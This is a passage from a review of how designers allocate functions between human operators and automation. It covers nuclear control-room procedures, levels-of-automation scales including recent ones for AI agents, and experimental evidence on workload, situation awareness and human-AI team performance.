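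The panel then reconsiders the valve sequence. If the sequence started automatically once the operator chose a generator, the operator might not notice which valves had moved. The panel decides that the operator should start the sequence with a separate command and confirm at the end that the generator is isolated. It also specifies that the operator can stop the sequence at any point, which would matter in the exceptional cases that Ginna's written procedure covers, such as an isolation valve that won't close.

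If a different panel had thought that no crew could reliably meet the deadline, it would have stopped at the first question and had to automate the whole function. The disagreement about conflicting readings would never have come up. The result depends heavily on this one judgement about timing, which is one of the few here that the designers could replace with a measurement, by timing crews in a simulator.

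### Six tests of the proposed allocation

The first round of decisions is deliberately quick and permissive. A second team then examines the proposals more strictly and rejects any that it isn't reasonably certain about. It applies six tests:

| Subject of the test | What the team considers |
|---|---|
| Performance of the control work | Whether operators can sense, interpret, decide and respond as the allocation requires |
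| Wider human needs | Shift length, stress, heat, noise, lighting, teamwork and supervision |
| Cost | Whether money spent on equipment would be better spent on people, or the reverse, and whether the plans are affordable |
| Support for the crew | Whether crew size, skills, training and written procedures match the work |
| Understanding of the plant | Whether operators will have enough information to maintain a good mental model |
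| Job satisfaction | Whether people will be content to do the job over the long term |

In most of the tests, the team considers functions individually and then together, to catch a job that is too much as a whole. In the tube rupture, for example, the same crew would have to identify the damaged generator, cool the reactor and lower its pressure within a short period. When an allocation fails, the designers may need to divide the function differently, change the equipment or the allocation, or improve the staffing and training plans.

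In the cost test, the team is supposed to ask early whether the training that an allocation relies on is realistic. Pulliam and colleagues say that managers who need savings usually look first at training and simulators, and are less likely to cut the main equipment. The plant then opens with equipment designed for well-trained operators and a training programme too small to produce them. This turns a sensible allocation into a bad one, even though the same functions are automated.

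For most of the design period, these tests consist of people reasoning about the proposals, because there is no plant to try out. The designers can add experimental results once they have something to test, such as a mock-up. The second team has much the same mix of professions as the first and works from the same records. It can catch an oversight or a contradiction, but if both teams share a mistaken belief about what operators can do, the allocation will probably pass.

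### Scoring the goodness of an allocation

Pulliam and colleagues knew that few American utilities were going to order new reactors soon, so they adapted the tests for existing control rooms. They kept the three tests that covered performance of the control work, wider human needs, and understanding of the plant. They dropped the cost test because the owner had already spent the money. They also left out crew size, training and procedures, which the regulator already had other ways to check, and job satisfaction, which a survey could measure.

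A reviewer of a finished plant can see the switches and interview the people who use them, but can't tell from the control room which functions the designers had in mind. Pulliam and colleagues expected few obviously dangerous allocations. They thought that most safety problems would come from many slightly poor allocations that together overloaded operators or deprived them of information. A reviewer who checked each allocation separately could miss these problems.

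They tried the adapted tests on the heating, ventilation and air-conditioning system of a plant they called Grand Tower No. 2. The evaluation produced a numerical profile of the allocations' "goodness" and a written assessment of how they might affect safety. For a new plant, designers would calculate the profile near the end of the design process, for functions that had already passed the tests.

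The score estimates how appropriate the allocation is for each function. It could help a reviewer compare functions or decide which to look at first. But it relies on expert judgement, so it isn't a measurement of how the plant performs. Showing that high scores mean good allocations would require comparing them with what happens in operation, such as how often crews make mistakes. The demonstration couldn't provide that comparison because Grand Tower No. 2 was a hypothetical plant assembled from parts of real designs.

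It also covered only the checking half of the procedure, so it gave no evidence that the ordered questions lead designers to better allocations than they would reach without them. Pulliam and colleagues nevertheless wrote that their steps would lead to an allocation that was optimal at the level of detail of an early design, and that the procedure should substantially improve designers' ability to allocate functions. They didn't expect it to solve the problem permanently, and called allocation "an intractable problem" that gets worse as systems grow more complex. At a minimum, they promised that designers would consider the problem in an orderly way.

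### Bringing in the people who will do the work

Some later methods grew out of sociotechnical design, an approach that began with studies of British coal mines around 1950. Its followers design the organisation of work and the technology together, because new equipment can disrupt a team that worked well with the old. Waterson, Older and Clegg were among those who continued to develop allocation procedures, in *Further Development of a New Method for Task Allocation in Complex Systems* (1997).

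*Function allocation in complex systems*, a 2013 article from the same broad tradition, argues for treating allocation as an explicit stage early in design. Pulliam and colleagues wanted the same in 1983, but their panel consists of specialists who consult operators. The 2013 article recommends involving a wide range of people with an interest in the system, including those who commission it and those who will use it. It also recommends basing decisions on evidence, discussing them in terms of risk, and revising them with techniques such as scenario planning.

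Scenarios suit this kind of discussion because operators can talk about a particular incident more easily than about an abstract function. For the tube rupture, a group could imagine that the level readings disagree, one isolation valve has stuck and the most experienced operator is on the phone. They could then discuss who would notice each problem and who would act on it. The 1983 panel would reach some of these questions when it checked all the functions together, but a scenario makes it easier to see what happens when several things go wrong in a particular order.

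The method is limited to the scenarios that participants think of. A wider group will probably think of more, but it will also bring more interests to the discussion. Managers may want a smaller crew, while operators may want to keep the parts of the job they enjoy, so they may not agree on an allocation even after imagining the same emergency together.

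## What are levels of automation, and can they tell a designer what to automate?

In the tube rupture example, the allocation panel chose an arrangement between manual and automatic control, in which software suggests which steam generator has ruptured and the operator decides. Scales of automation give such arrangements a name and a number. The best-known scale, from 1978, was meant for underwater robots, but researchers later based design methods on it. They still disagree about whether a scale can help a designer choose an arrangement or can only describe one already chosen.

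### Ten levels for an undersea robot

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could remotely control underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a remotely controlled machine that lets someone work in a place too distant or dangerous to visit. In the 1970s, divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, but nobody could build a robot that would do unfamiliar jobs on the seabed by itself. Fixed automation was unsuitable because many of the jobs were different each time. Engineers therefore looked for ways to divide control between a person and a computer.

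An experimental system at MIT from the same period shows how this could work. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator guided a robot arm to the nut, recorded the position and entered a short program. The arm then gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set limit, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm went back and turned it again. When the nut came free, control returned to the operator, who could also interrupt the program at any point by pulling on the control stick.

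Neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes this very well. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten possible arrangements. Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report for NASA on cockpit automation, reproduces them in a table, which reads roughly like this:

| Level | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out |
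| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person needn't follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did |
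| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person |

This single scale combines different kinds of change. From level 1 to level 4, the computer takes over more of the decision-making. If the person does nothing, the computer waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, only the computer's reporting changes.

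In the original scale, level 1 isn't fully manual, because the computer still carries out the person's instructions. That makes sense for a robot arm on the seabed, but less so for a valve that someone could turn by hand. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) revised the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They changed level 1 to mean no help from a computer, and level 3 from a suggestion to a shortlist. A reader told that a system is "at level 3" therefore needs to know which version the writer was using.

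### Dividing the work before numbering it

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the computer does. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided control work into four functions: monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The person, the computer or both can perform each function, so there are 81 (3⁴) combinations. They chose ten of these, looking for alternatives to giving each task entirely to a person or a machine. They hoped that people who kept some of the work would also keep track of the situation.

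| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
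| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A higher number here doesn't always mean the computer does more of everything. From level 7 to level 8, for instance, the computer takes over selecting an option, but the person regains a part in generating the options. A similar exchange happens from level 3 to level 4 and from level 6 to level 7. Ordering the ten combinations therefore required a judgement about which functions matter most.

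Parasuraman and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the single number with a level that designers set separately for each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a nuclear plant's computerised procedures can gather and evaluate the readings for each step while the operator still decides and acts, so the level of automation is high for the first two stages and low for the last two.

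The 1978 wording fits the last two stages best, because a sensor doesn't suggest actions or wait for approval. For acquiring information, a low level might mean moving a camera to scan an area, a middle level highlighting some of the readings, and a high level hiding readings the software classifies as unimportant. For analysis, a low level might mean projecting a trend, and a high level combining many readings into one assessment. Designers therefore need a different scale for each stage, and level 6 at one stage isn't equivalent to level 6 at another.

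For the same reason, averaging the levels makes little sense. The numbers rank the levels, like places in a race, but don't measure the distance between them. A system at level 9 for analysis and level 1 for action averages 5, but it is very different from a system at level 5 for both.

Wickens and other researchers later combined stage and level into a degree of automation. The degree rises when a designer chooses a higher level at the same stage or moves automation to a later stage. If two designs are the same except that one also closes the valves, that one has the higher degree. But if one design automates analysis much more and the other automates action slightly more, designers can't rank them unless somebody decides how many levels of analysis are worth one level of action.

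### The 2000 design procedure

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted their model to help designers decide what to automate, and how far. Like Dekker and Woods two years later, they held that automation changes people's work and doesn't simply replace part of it, so the effects on people come first in the procedure:

1. For a given function, decide which of the four stages to automate.
2. Choose a provisional level for each stage.
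3. Test the choice against four primary criteria, all concerned with human performance. These are mental workload, situation awareness, complacency (checking the automation too little because it usually works) and the loss of skills through lack of practice. Adjust the levels.
4. Test the adjusted design against secondary criteria, chiefly how reliable the automation is and how costly a wrong decision or action would be. Adjust again.
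5. Repeat until the levels pass both sets of tests.

Suppose a design team applies this to isolating a ruptured steam generator, again with invented answers. Its first proposal is ambitious. Software gathers the water levels and radiation readings, combines them and identifies the damaged generator. It then announces that it will isolate that generator in two minutes, and closes the valves unless the operator stops it, which is level 6.

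The team then considers the effects on people. Workload would fall, which would free the crew for other urgent work. But a busy operator might let the two minutes pass without looking at the readings, and so lose track of which generator is still available for cooling. The team also worries about complacency, especially if the software has been right in every training exercise. Skill loss matters less than the team expected, because tube ruptures are so rare that operators already learn to identify them in a simulator and could keep practising there. The team lowers the decision stage to level 5, so the software waits for approval.

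The team next considers reliability and the consequences of error. The software can't use evidence that reaches the crew by telephone, and the team judges isolating the wrong generator to be much worse than a few more minutes of leakage. The team therefore lowers the decision stage again, to level 4, where the software makes a suggestion but the operator must choose a generator and start the valve sequence with a separate command.

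When the team repeats the workload test on the second pass, the operator has more to do, and the team is no longer sure that every crew would finish within thirty minutes. It could accept that risk, improve the display, or go back to level 5. Each lower level gives the operator a better chance of catching a mistake but takes more time, and the procedure has no rule for deciding how much extra time is acceptable.

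The design is close to the one the panel reached with the 1983 questions. The comparison is a weak test of either method, because both used much the same invented concerns.

### Which steps are rules?

| Step | What the model fixes | What the team must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | The four stages | Where one stage ends and the next begins |
| Choosing provisional levels | The range, from manual to automatic | Which level to try at each stage |
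| Testing the effects on people | The four primary criteria | How large each effect will be, and how much of it is acceptable |
| Testing reliability and cost | The secondary criteria | How often the automation will fail in real conditions, and how bad each outcome is |
| Repeating | The order of the tests | When the design is good enough |

The middle column contains no rule for turning the test results into a level, so the procedure is structured expert judgement under the definitions used here. Parasuraman and colleagues nevertheless describe their model as "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate. That description is reasonable if it means that the criteria come from research on human performance instead of from what engineers find easy to build, but two teams using the model could still reach different answers.

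Johnson similarly complains that the 2000 paper evaluates its criteria only with general heuristics, such as a discussion of how automation can raise or lower workload depending on the circumstances. A designer needs to know how automation will affect a particular crew's workload in a particular emergency. Teams can measure some of these effects in a simulator or estimate them with quantitative models. This would replace some of the judgement in the third row of the table, but teams would still have to decide how much workload is too much.

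The closest the 2000 paper comes to a rule is general advice that designers can automate the information stages to a high level if the automation is reliable, but should be more cautious about automating decisions when a mistake would be dangerous. The advice makes an exception for cases where a person couldn't respond in time. The tube rupture response fits this advice fairly well. The reactor trips automatically because the trip has to happen quickly, and the crew still handles isolation. But isolation is a hard case because it isn't clear whether thirty minutes is enough time, and the advice doesn't cover such cases.

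### NASA's questionnaire

*Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003) describes a more formal method built by engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Their team was developing a prototype flight management system for a future spacecraft, and people kept asking how autonomous it should be. The team found no standard way to answer. Much of the literature assumed that every system should become as autonomous as possible, but they thought the right level would vary by function.

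Their scale has eight levels and four columns, for observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The columns come from US Air Force officer John Boyd's description of decision-making for combat, and they closely match the four stages in the 2000 model. At the bottom of each column, the person does the work. In the middle, the person and the computer share it. Towards the top, the computer works independently and the person has less and less access to what it is doing.

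People who know a function answer a questionnaire about it, and the tool converts their answers into a recommended level. The questions cover the most autonomy that the designers and users would trust the software with, and the most that would be worth its cost.

Suppose a simplified version of the method always takes the lower of two limits. If the answers about trust support at most level 4 for deciding which generator to isolate, and the answers about cost justify up to level 6, the recommendation is level 4. The fixed rule makes this version a formal method, unlike the 2000 procedure.

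As with the scoring sheet, though, the inputs are opinions, so a team whose members had worked with unreliable software might get level 2 for the same function. The engineers who wrote the questionnaire also partly decided how every later function would be allocated, before they knew what those functions would be.

A questionnaire is still useful because it makes a group consider the same points for every function. A spacecraft has many functions, and a group that debated each from scratch might judge the hundredth differently from the first simply because its members were tired. If two people disagree about the recommended level, they can look for the answer that caused the difference. However, asking about trust is a problem with new technology, because people's trust may depend more on familiarity than on how well the software performs. If a team gives low answers because nobody has used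 the software yet, the recommended level will be low, and nobody will gain the experience that might justify a higher one.

### The dispute over levels as a design guide

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board considered them counterproductive because they focused attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operators worked together. It proposed replacing them with a framework in which designers state which mental work goes to people and which to computers. Designers must also consider how this division changes between phases of a mission and between people at different ranks, and what they give up by choosing it.

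The board was right that a single level can be misleading when a system's autonomy changes during a mission. A surveillance drone might fly itself to an area, follow an operator's instructions closely while it is there, and return on its own if it loses contact. But this is an objection to giving a whole system one level. Parasuraman and colleagues had already treated the stages separately, and the NASA team had done the same for functions. A designer could also set different levels for different phases, although the table would soon become large.

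In *The Risks of Discretization* (2018), Christopher Miller argued that any scale of levels, even a good one, reduces many possible relationships between a person and a machine to a few categories, and that some of the lost differences may be important. In the tube rupture, two control rooms could both have software that names a generator and waits for approval. One displays the readings behind the suggestion, with a warning that two of them conflict, and the other displays only the name. Both are at level 5, but an operator is much more likely to catch a mistake in the first.

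Miller's objection applies to some extent to every summary, but designers need summaries because a team comparing forty functions can't keep every detail of every display in mind. Keeping only the number in the design documents is dangerous, because engineers who later simplify the display could then claim that they hadn't changed the allocation.

Kaber, who helped write the 1999 scale, questioned the assumptions behind such scales in the lead paper of a 2018 special issue. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he listed several existing criticisms, including that some levels should never be used, that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they address the wrong design question. He also sketched levels for automated vehicles that differ from those of SAE, the engineering society whose levels the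 car industry uses. Kaber's level 3 involves more human interaction than SAE's, so the driver's work at that level would differ between the two scales.

The criticism about responsibility is serious for designers. Johnson distinguishes authority, which is having the resources to perform a function, from responsibility, which is being accountable to an organisation or a court for the result. In a cockpit, the automation may have the authority to change the aircraft's speed while the pilots remain responsible for it. The pilots then have to keep judging whether the automation is behaving correctly, and they may lack the information or the means to overrule it. A designer can raise a function's level of automation without noticing this extra work, because the scale doesn't record it.

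Johnson describes another problem, which arises when designers choose levels function by function. If they automate whatever the technology can handle, pilots are left with the remaining tasks, which may not form a sensible job. When two pilots divide a flight so that one flies and the other does not, each knows what to expect of the other. They have no similarly simple way to know what to expect of a cockpit with twenty separately chosen levels of automation.

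Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, focused on evidence in their reply to Kaber. They agreed with him that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, which leaves a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and what people observe in real plants. They wanted researchers to study the problems that designers of real operating environments face, and to spend less time on constrained, artificial situations. They even suggested that researchers might abandon levels in models for automation design.

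This would especially undermine the 2000 procedure. A team following the procedure changes levels because it expects the change to affect workload or situation awareness. If those effects are unpredictable in a real control room, the team can still use the levels to describe its options, but has little basis for preferring one. Experiments disagree about how well such effects can be predicted.

Endsley, Sheridan and Wickens all defended levels in the same issue, but they made somewhat different claims. Endsley argued that the designer of an autonomous system has to decide how much of each function it will perform, whatever that decision is called. She treated the level as one of several choices that affect how well people can oversee the system, along with how detailed the operator's instructions must be and whether the allocation changes during operation. Sheridan treated levels as a simple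 way to think about the options, not as a rule for choosing among them. Wickens made the strongest claim, that the stage and level of automation help predict how people will perform, both when the automation works and when it fails.

Endsley's and Sheridan's defences are easier to accept because they are more modest. Designers do have to choose between software that waits for approval and software that acts unless someone objects, and a scale helps them remember both options. But neither defence gives them a reason to pick one. Wickens's claim would give them part of a reason, because if a higher degree of automation reliably made people slower to recover from its failures, designers could weigh that against the benefits.

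A list of options can include bad ones, which answers the complaint that some levels should never be used. For example, software that controls a reactor valve and decides for itself whether to tell anyone would probably be unacceptable. The NRC staff's *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* found that many of the allocation methods published since 1983 are qualitative and descriptive. Levels of automation largely fit that description, since they give a team precise words for its options and leave the choice to the team.

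### Autonomy scales for AI agents

Researchers have recently proposed similar scales for AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps with software tools. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
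| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and work together, and either can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, but asks for approval in risky situations or when it gets stuck |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch it or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer could make a very capable agent that constantly asks for permission, or a poor one that never asks. The scale is relevant to allocation because the developer has to choose a level and can't infer it from the agent's test scores alone. But the choice depends on the developer's judgement of the task and its risks. Feng and colleagues also suggest that an outside body could certify an agent's level, which would use the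 scale to classify a finished product.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues instead base their levels on how much control a language model has over the program around it. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), the lowest level is a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels the model chooses which functions to run and whether to continue, and at the highest it can write and run new code without human limits. They argue that the risks to people grow as people give up control, and that developers shouldn't build agents at the highest level. This guidance on allocation rules out only that level, so a hospital choosing between two lower levels for an agent that schedules appointments would need other guidance.

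The original ten levels are also still used for classification. Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance*, analysed 86 papers about software that helps people explore data through interactive charts. They used the 2000 version of the scale to describe how much each system automates, along with features such as what the person contributes and how the developers evaluated the system. A scale used this way only has to let readers compare systems whose developers describe them differently, and doesn't need to predict anything.

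Agents make it harder to give a product a single level. A coding agent might read files without asking, request approval before it deletes one, and run tests on its own and report the results afterwards. On the 1978 scale, the deletion is at level 5 and the tests are at level 7. The user may also change these permissions during the job. A level therefore describes one kind of action under one set of permissions. NASA's engineers similarly set levels for individual functions.

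Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, have designers specify who performs each activity in a research project and who has the authority to make the important decisions about it, instead of using a scale. Different people or agents can control generating a hypothesis, choosing it for further work, approving an experiment and stopping that experiment. For example, an agent with the role of "critic" may find a serious flaw but have no power to stop the work. This is close to what the Defense Science Board wanted in 2012, and it records the difference between doing the work and having the authority to approve it, which a single level does not show.

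The designer must still decide who gets the authority. Zheng and colleagues suggest delegating routine and reversible actions broadly and requiring stronger authorisation for those that are costly, risky or hard to undo. That resembles the 2000 procedure's test of the cost of outcomes, and someone must again judge which actions are risky. They add that human approval means something only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and refuse. A researcher with formal authority over experiments could still approve forty in an afternoon without reading the results.

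## How well can the effects of an allocation on people be predicted?

A design team choosing between levels of automation on paper needs to predict roughly how each option will affect the operators. It could instead measure their workload and situation awareness in the finished control room, but changing the allocation would be expensive by then.

### The work that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial process plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves operators with the tasks nobody has worked out how to automate. They also have to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

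Taking over from automation requires skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. These skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent years watching the automation may perform like a beginner, and will have to take over when something is wrong with the plant and the work is harder than usual. Bainbridge also noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

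Monitoring an automated system is also difficult, as Fitts and colleagues had warned in 1951. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the designers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person has no good way to check those decisions as they happen.

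Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills operators had learned by running plants manually, and that later operators would lack those skills. Operators of the most reliable automation might need the most expensive training, because they would get the least practice on the job. People may also refuse the allocation they are given. Operators at one automated plant she knew of switched the process to manual on night shifts unless managers were there.

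These predictions give the direction of an effect but not its size, and some of the research Bainbridge reviewed suggests why the size is hard to predict. In work by Ephrath and Young, people controlled a single process better by hand, but in a complex cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot. In another of Ephrath's experiments, computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work. To predict even the direction, a designer would have to know how busy the operators will be and whether they will rely on the automation.

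### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

The best-known attempt to combine the evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. They collected 18 experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They expected a higher degree to help while the automation worked and to hurt when it failed, a pattern researchers call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

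Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation. Manual control got 0, the least automated design 1, the next 2, and so on. They also ranked the conditions by their results, treating two as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They used ranks because few of the original papers gave effect sizes. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

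Suppose people in an experiment do significantly better with the most automated of three designs than with the other two, and their results with those two don't differ significantly. Tau is 0.82 whether the improvement was 2 per cent or 50 per cent. The averages below therefore measure how consistently the results went in one direction, and a designer can't convert them into minutes saved or errors added.

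| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Results of individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Better with more automation in twelve, worse in one, no relation in three |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in five |
| Performance on a second task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 | Better in three, no relation in five |
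| Performance on a second task after a breakdown | 3 | 0 | No relation |
| Workload, as rated by the participants | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in six, higher in two, no relation in four |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse in five, better in two, no relation in four |

The benefit in routine conditions is the most secure result and the least surprising. According to the meta-analysis, companies would hardly install automation that didn't improve performance or reduce workload. The workload result fell short of the critical value in its significance test. The situation awareness result is hard to interpret because it mixes direct tests of what people knew with errors that might indicate poor awareness, such as following the automation's wrong advice.

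Onnasch and her colleagues nevertheless concluded that an allocation can either improve routine performance and keep workload low or protect awareness, but not both. They found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without a loss of awareness, so they doubted the common advice to choose a medium level.

They did think the most important boundary was between automation that analyses information and automation that helps choose an action. They argue that people who choose an action themselves have to think about the situation, which prepares them to take over. In the tube rupture, software that identifies the generator with the broken tube would be on the safer side of this boundary, while software that prompts the operator to isolate that generator would be on the riskier side. They recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery from failures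 is a serious concern.

The evidence for the boundary comes from six experiments that compared designs on either side of it. Among these, the average correlation rises to +0.68 for routine performance and falls to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Manzey was an author of both. The boundary is therefore a plausible hypothesis with some support from one research group.

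### Do licensed operators show the same trade-off?

Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two used military personnel, one air traffic controllers and one airline pilots. Automation improved routine performance for the pilots, made it worse in one of the military experiments and had no significant effect in the other two. None of the three that measured situation awareness found an effect on it. Only the experiment with controllers tested what happened after the automation broke down, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning remarked that removing these four experiments would presumably improve the meta-analysis's predictions, but only for tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

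In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested for the trade-off known as the lumberjack effect in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear control room. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. Their situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect would have reduced it. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple work to complex work.

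Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment hadn't tested a failure of the automation. The automation was a computerised procedure system that helped crews test the plant's pressure relief system, and the researchers compared a manual version with three degrees of automation. The failure they introduced was a valve that wouldn't close, while the procedure system kept working. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues said a proper test would make the procedure system itself disappear or give wrong instructions.

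This is their best objection. When a steam generator tube breaks, software that can identify the affected generator will probably help the crew, but if it identifies the wrong one, they may be worse off for having relied on it. A designer has to plan for failures of the automation as well as of the plant. The experiment is reassuring about plant failures when the software works, but it can't show how crews would cope when the software is wrong.

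They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, for which operators had to say how important different plant parameters were at a given moment. An operator could give a good answer from general knowledge of the plant, knowing that a valve's position mattered without knowing whether the valve was open. Part of the measured increase might therefore not have been an increase in awareness.

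The study may simply have had too few crews to detect an effect on failure performance. It had eight in each condition, and Wickens and colleagues asked whether that was enough. The small sample is a poor explanation for the increase in awareness, however, because that increase was large enough to detect. Whether it counts against the lumberjack effect depends on how awareness was measured.

The crews reported more problems with being "out of the loop" as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the performance measures showed no such effect. Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight because those questions were the most relevant to the dispute. They also noted that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it couldn't test the whole trade-off.

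Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They argue reasonably that anyone who wants designers of nuclear plants to rely on the lumberjack effect should show that it holds for the people who run those plants, which the meta-analysis doesn't do. But the simulator experiment doesn't show that the effect is absent. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for complex work and call for more research of the same kind.

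### Students running an automated emergency procedure

More recent evidence shows how hard workload is to predict, though it doesn't settle the dispute. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025), students worked through an emergency procedure on a touchscreen simulator. In one condition, the automation acted only when the student told it to, while in the other it ran by itself unless particular circumstances required a person. Each of the main workload comparisons used data from between 30 and 44 students.

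The students rated their overall workload slightly higher when the automation ran by itself, at 25 out of 100 compared with 22, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also felt significantly more time pressure, with an average rating of 28 compared with 19. But they responded about a fifth faster to a second task, which researchers usually take as a sign that the main task is leaving people more attention to spare. A designer would therefore conclude that the more automated version was harder if they used the time-pressure ratings, but easier if they used the response times on the second task.

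One possible reason is that automation that runs by itself also sets the pace. A student who has to approve each action can pause to read the screen, while one who is monitoring has to keep up. If that is right, the software's speed could matter as much as its level of automation, and a designer could change the speed without changing the allocation.

Schreck and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier experiment in which crews of three students used a similar procedure without automation. Overall workload was 31 in the earlier experiment and 22 for the students in the new one who approved each action. But the students in the new experiment worked alone and did slightly different tasks in a different order, so automation may not be the reason for the difference.

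The experiment measured workload and trust, but not situation awareness or recovery from a failure of the automation. It also didn't establish whether licensed operators would react as the students did. The NRC has studied common control-room tasks in three experiments with novices and a fourth with formerly licensed operators, and it considers the fourth further validation of the earlier findings. That gives some support for using novices to study how demanding those tasks are, but not for using them to study skill loss or overreliance, which depend on years of experience that novices don't have.

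### What people do with the time they save

Another difficulty is that findings can conflict. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier researchers had found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others had found that it made little difference compared with manual driving.

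Part of the explanation may be how drivers use the attention that automation frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, reports that drivers lose situation awareness when they turn to other tasks. Adaptive cruise control manages speed, so the driver still has to watch the road. Drivers of highly automated cars can look away, but whether they do depends partly on the driver. In a control room, whether operators turned to other tasks would depend on what else they had to do and what their supervisors expected of them, and a level of automation doesn't include either.

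Predictions are weaker still for office work. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* for their implications for business software. They warn that much of this research studies people controlling complex technical systems, often in emergencies, so it may not transfer to office tasks such as processing invoices. Some effects also change over time. For example, automation can increase workload at first, but the increase fades as people learn to use it, so a short experiment could give a misleading prediction of long-term effects.

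### Do people and AI do better together?

A team may also want to know whether a person and a machine will perform better together than either would alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. Unlike the 2014 meta-analysis, this one used effect sizes.

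On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combinations usually did better than people working alone, so a company that compared its staff only before and after they got the AI would see an improvement and could easily miss that the AI alone would have done better.

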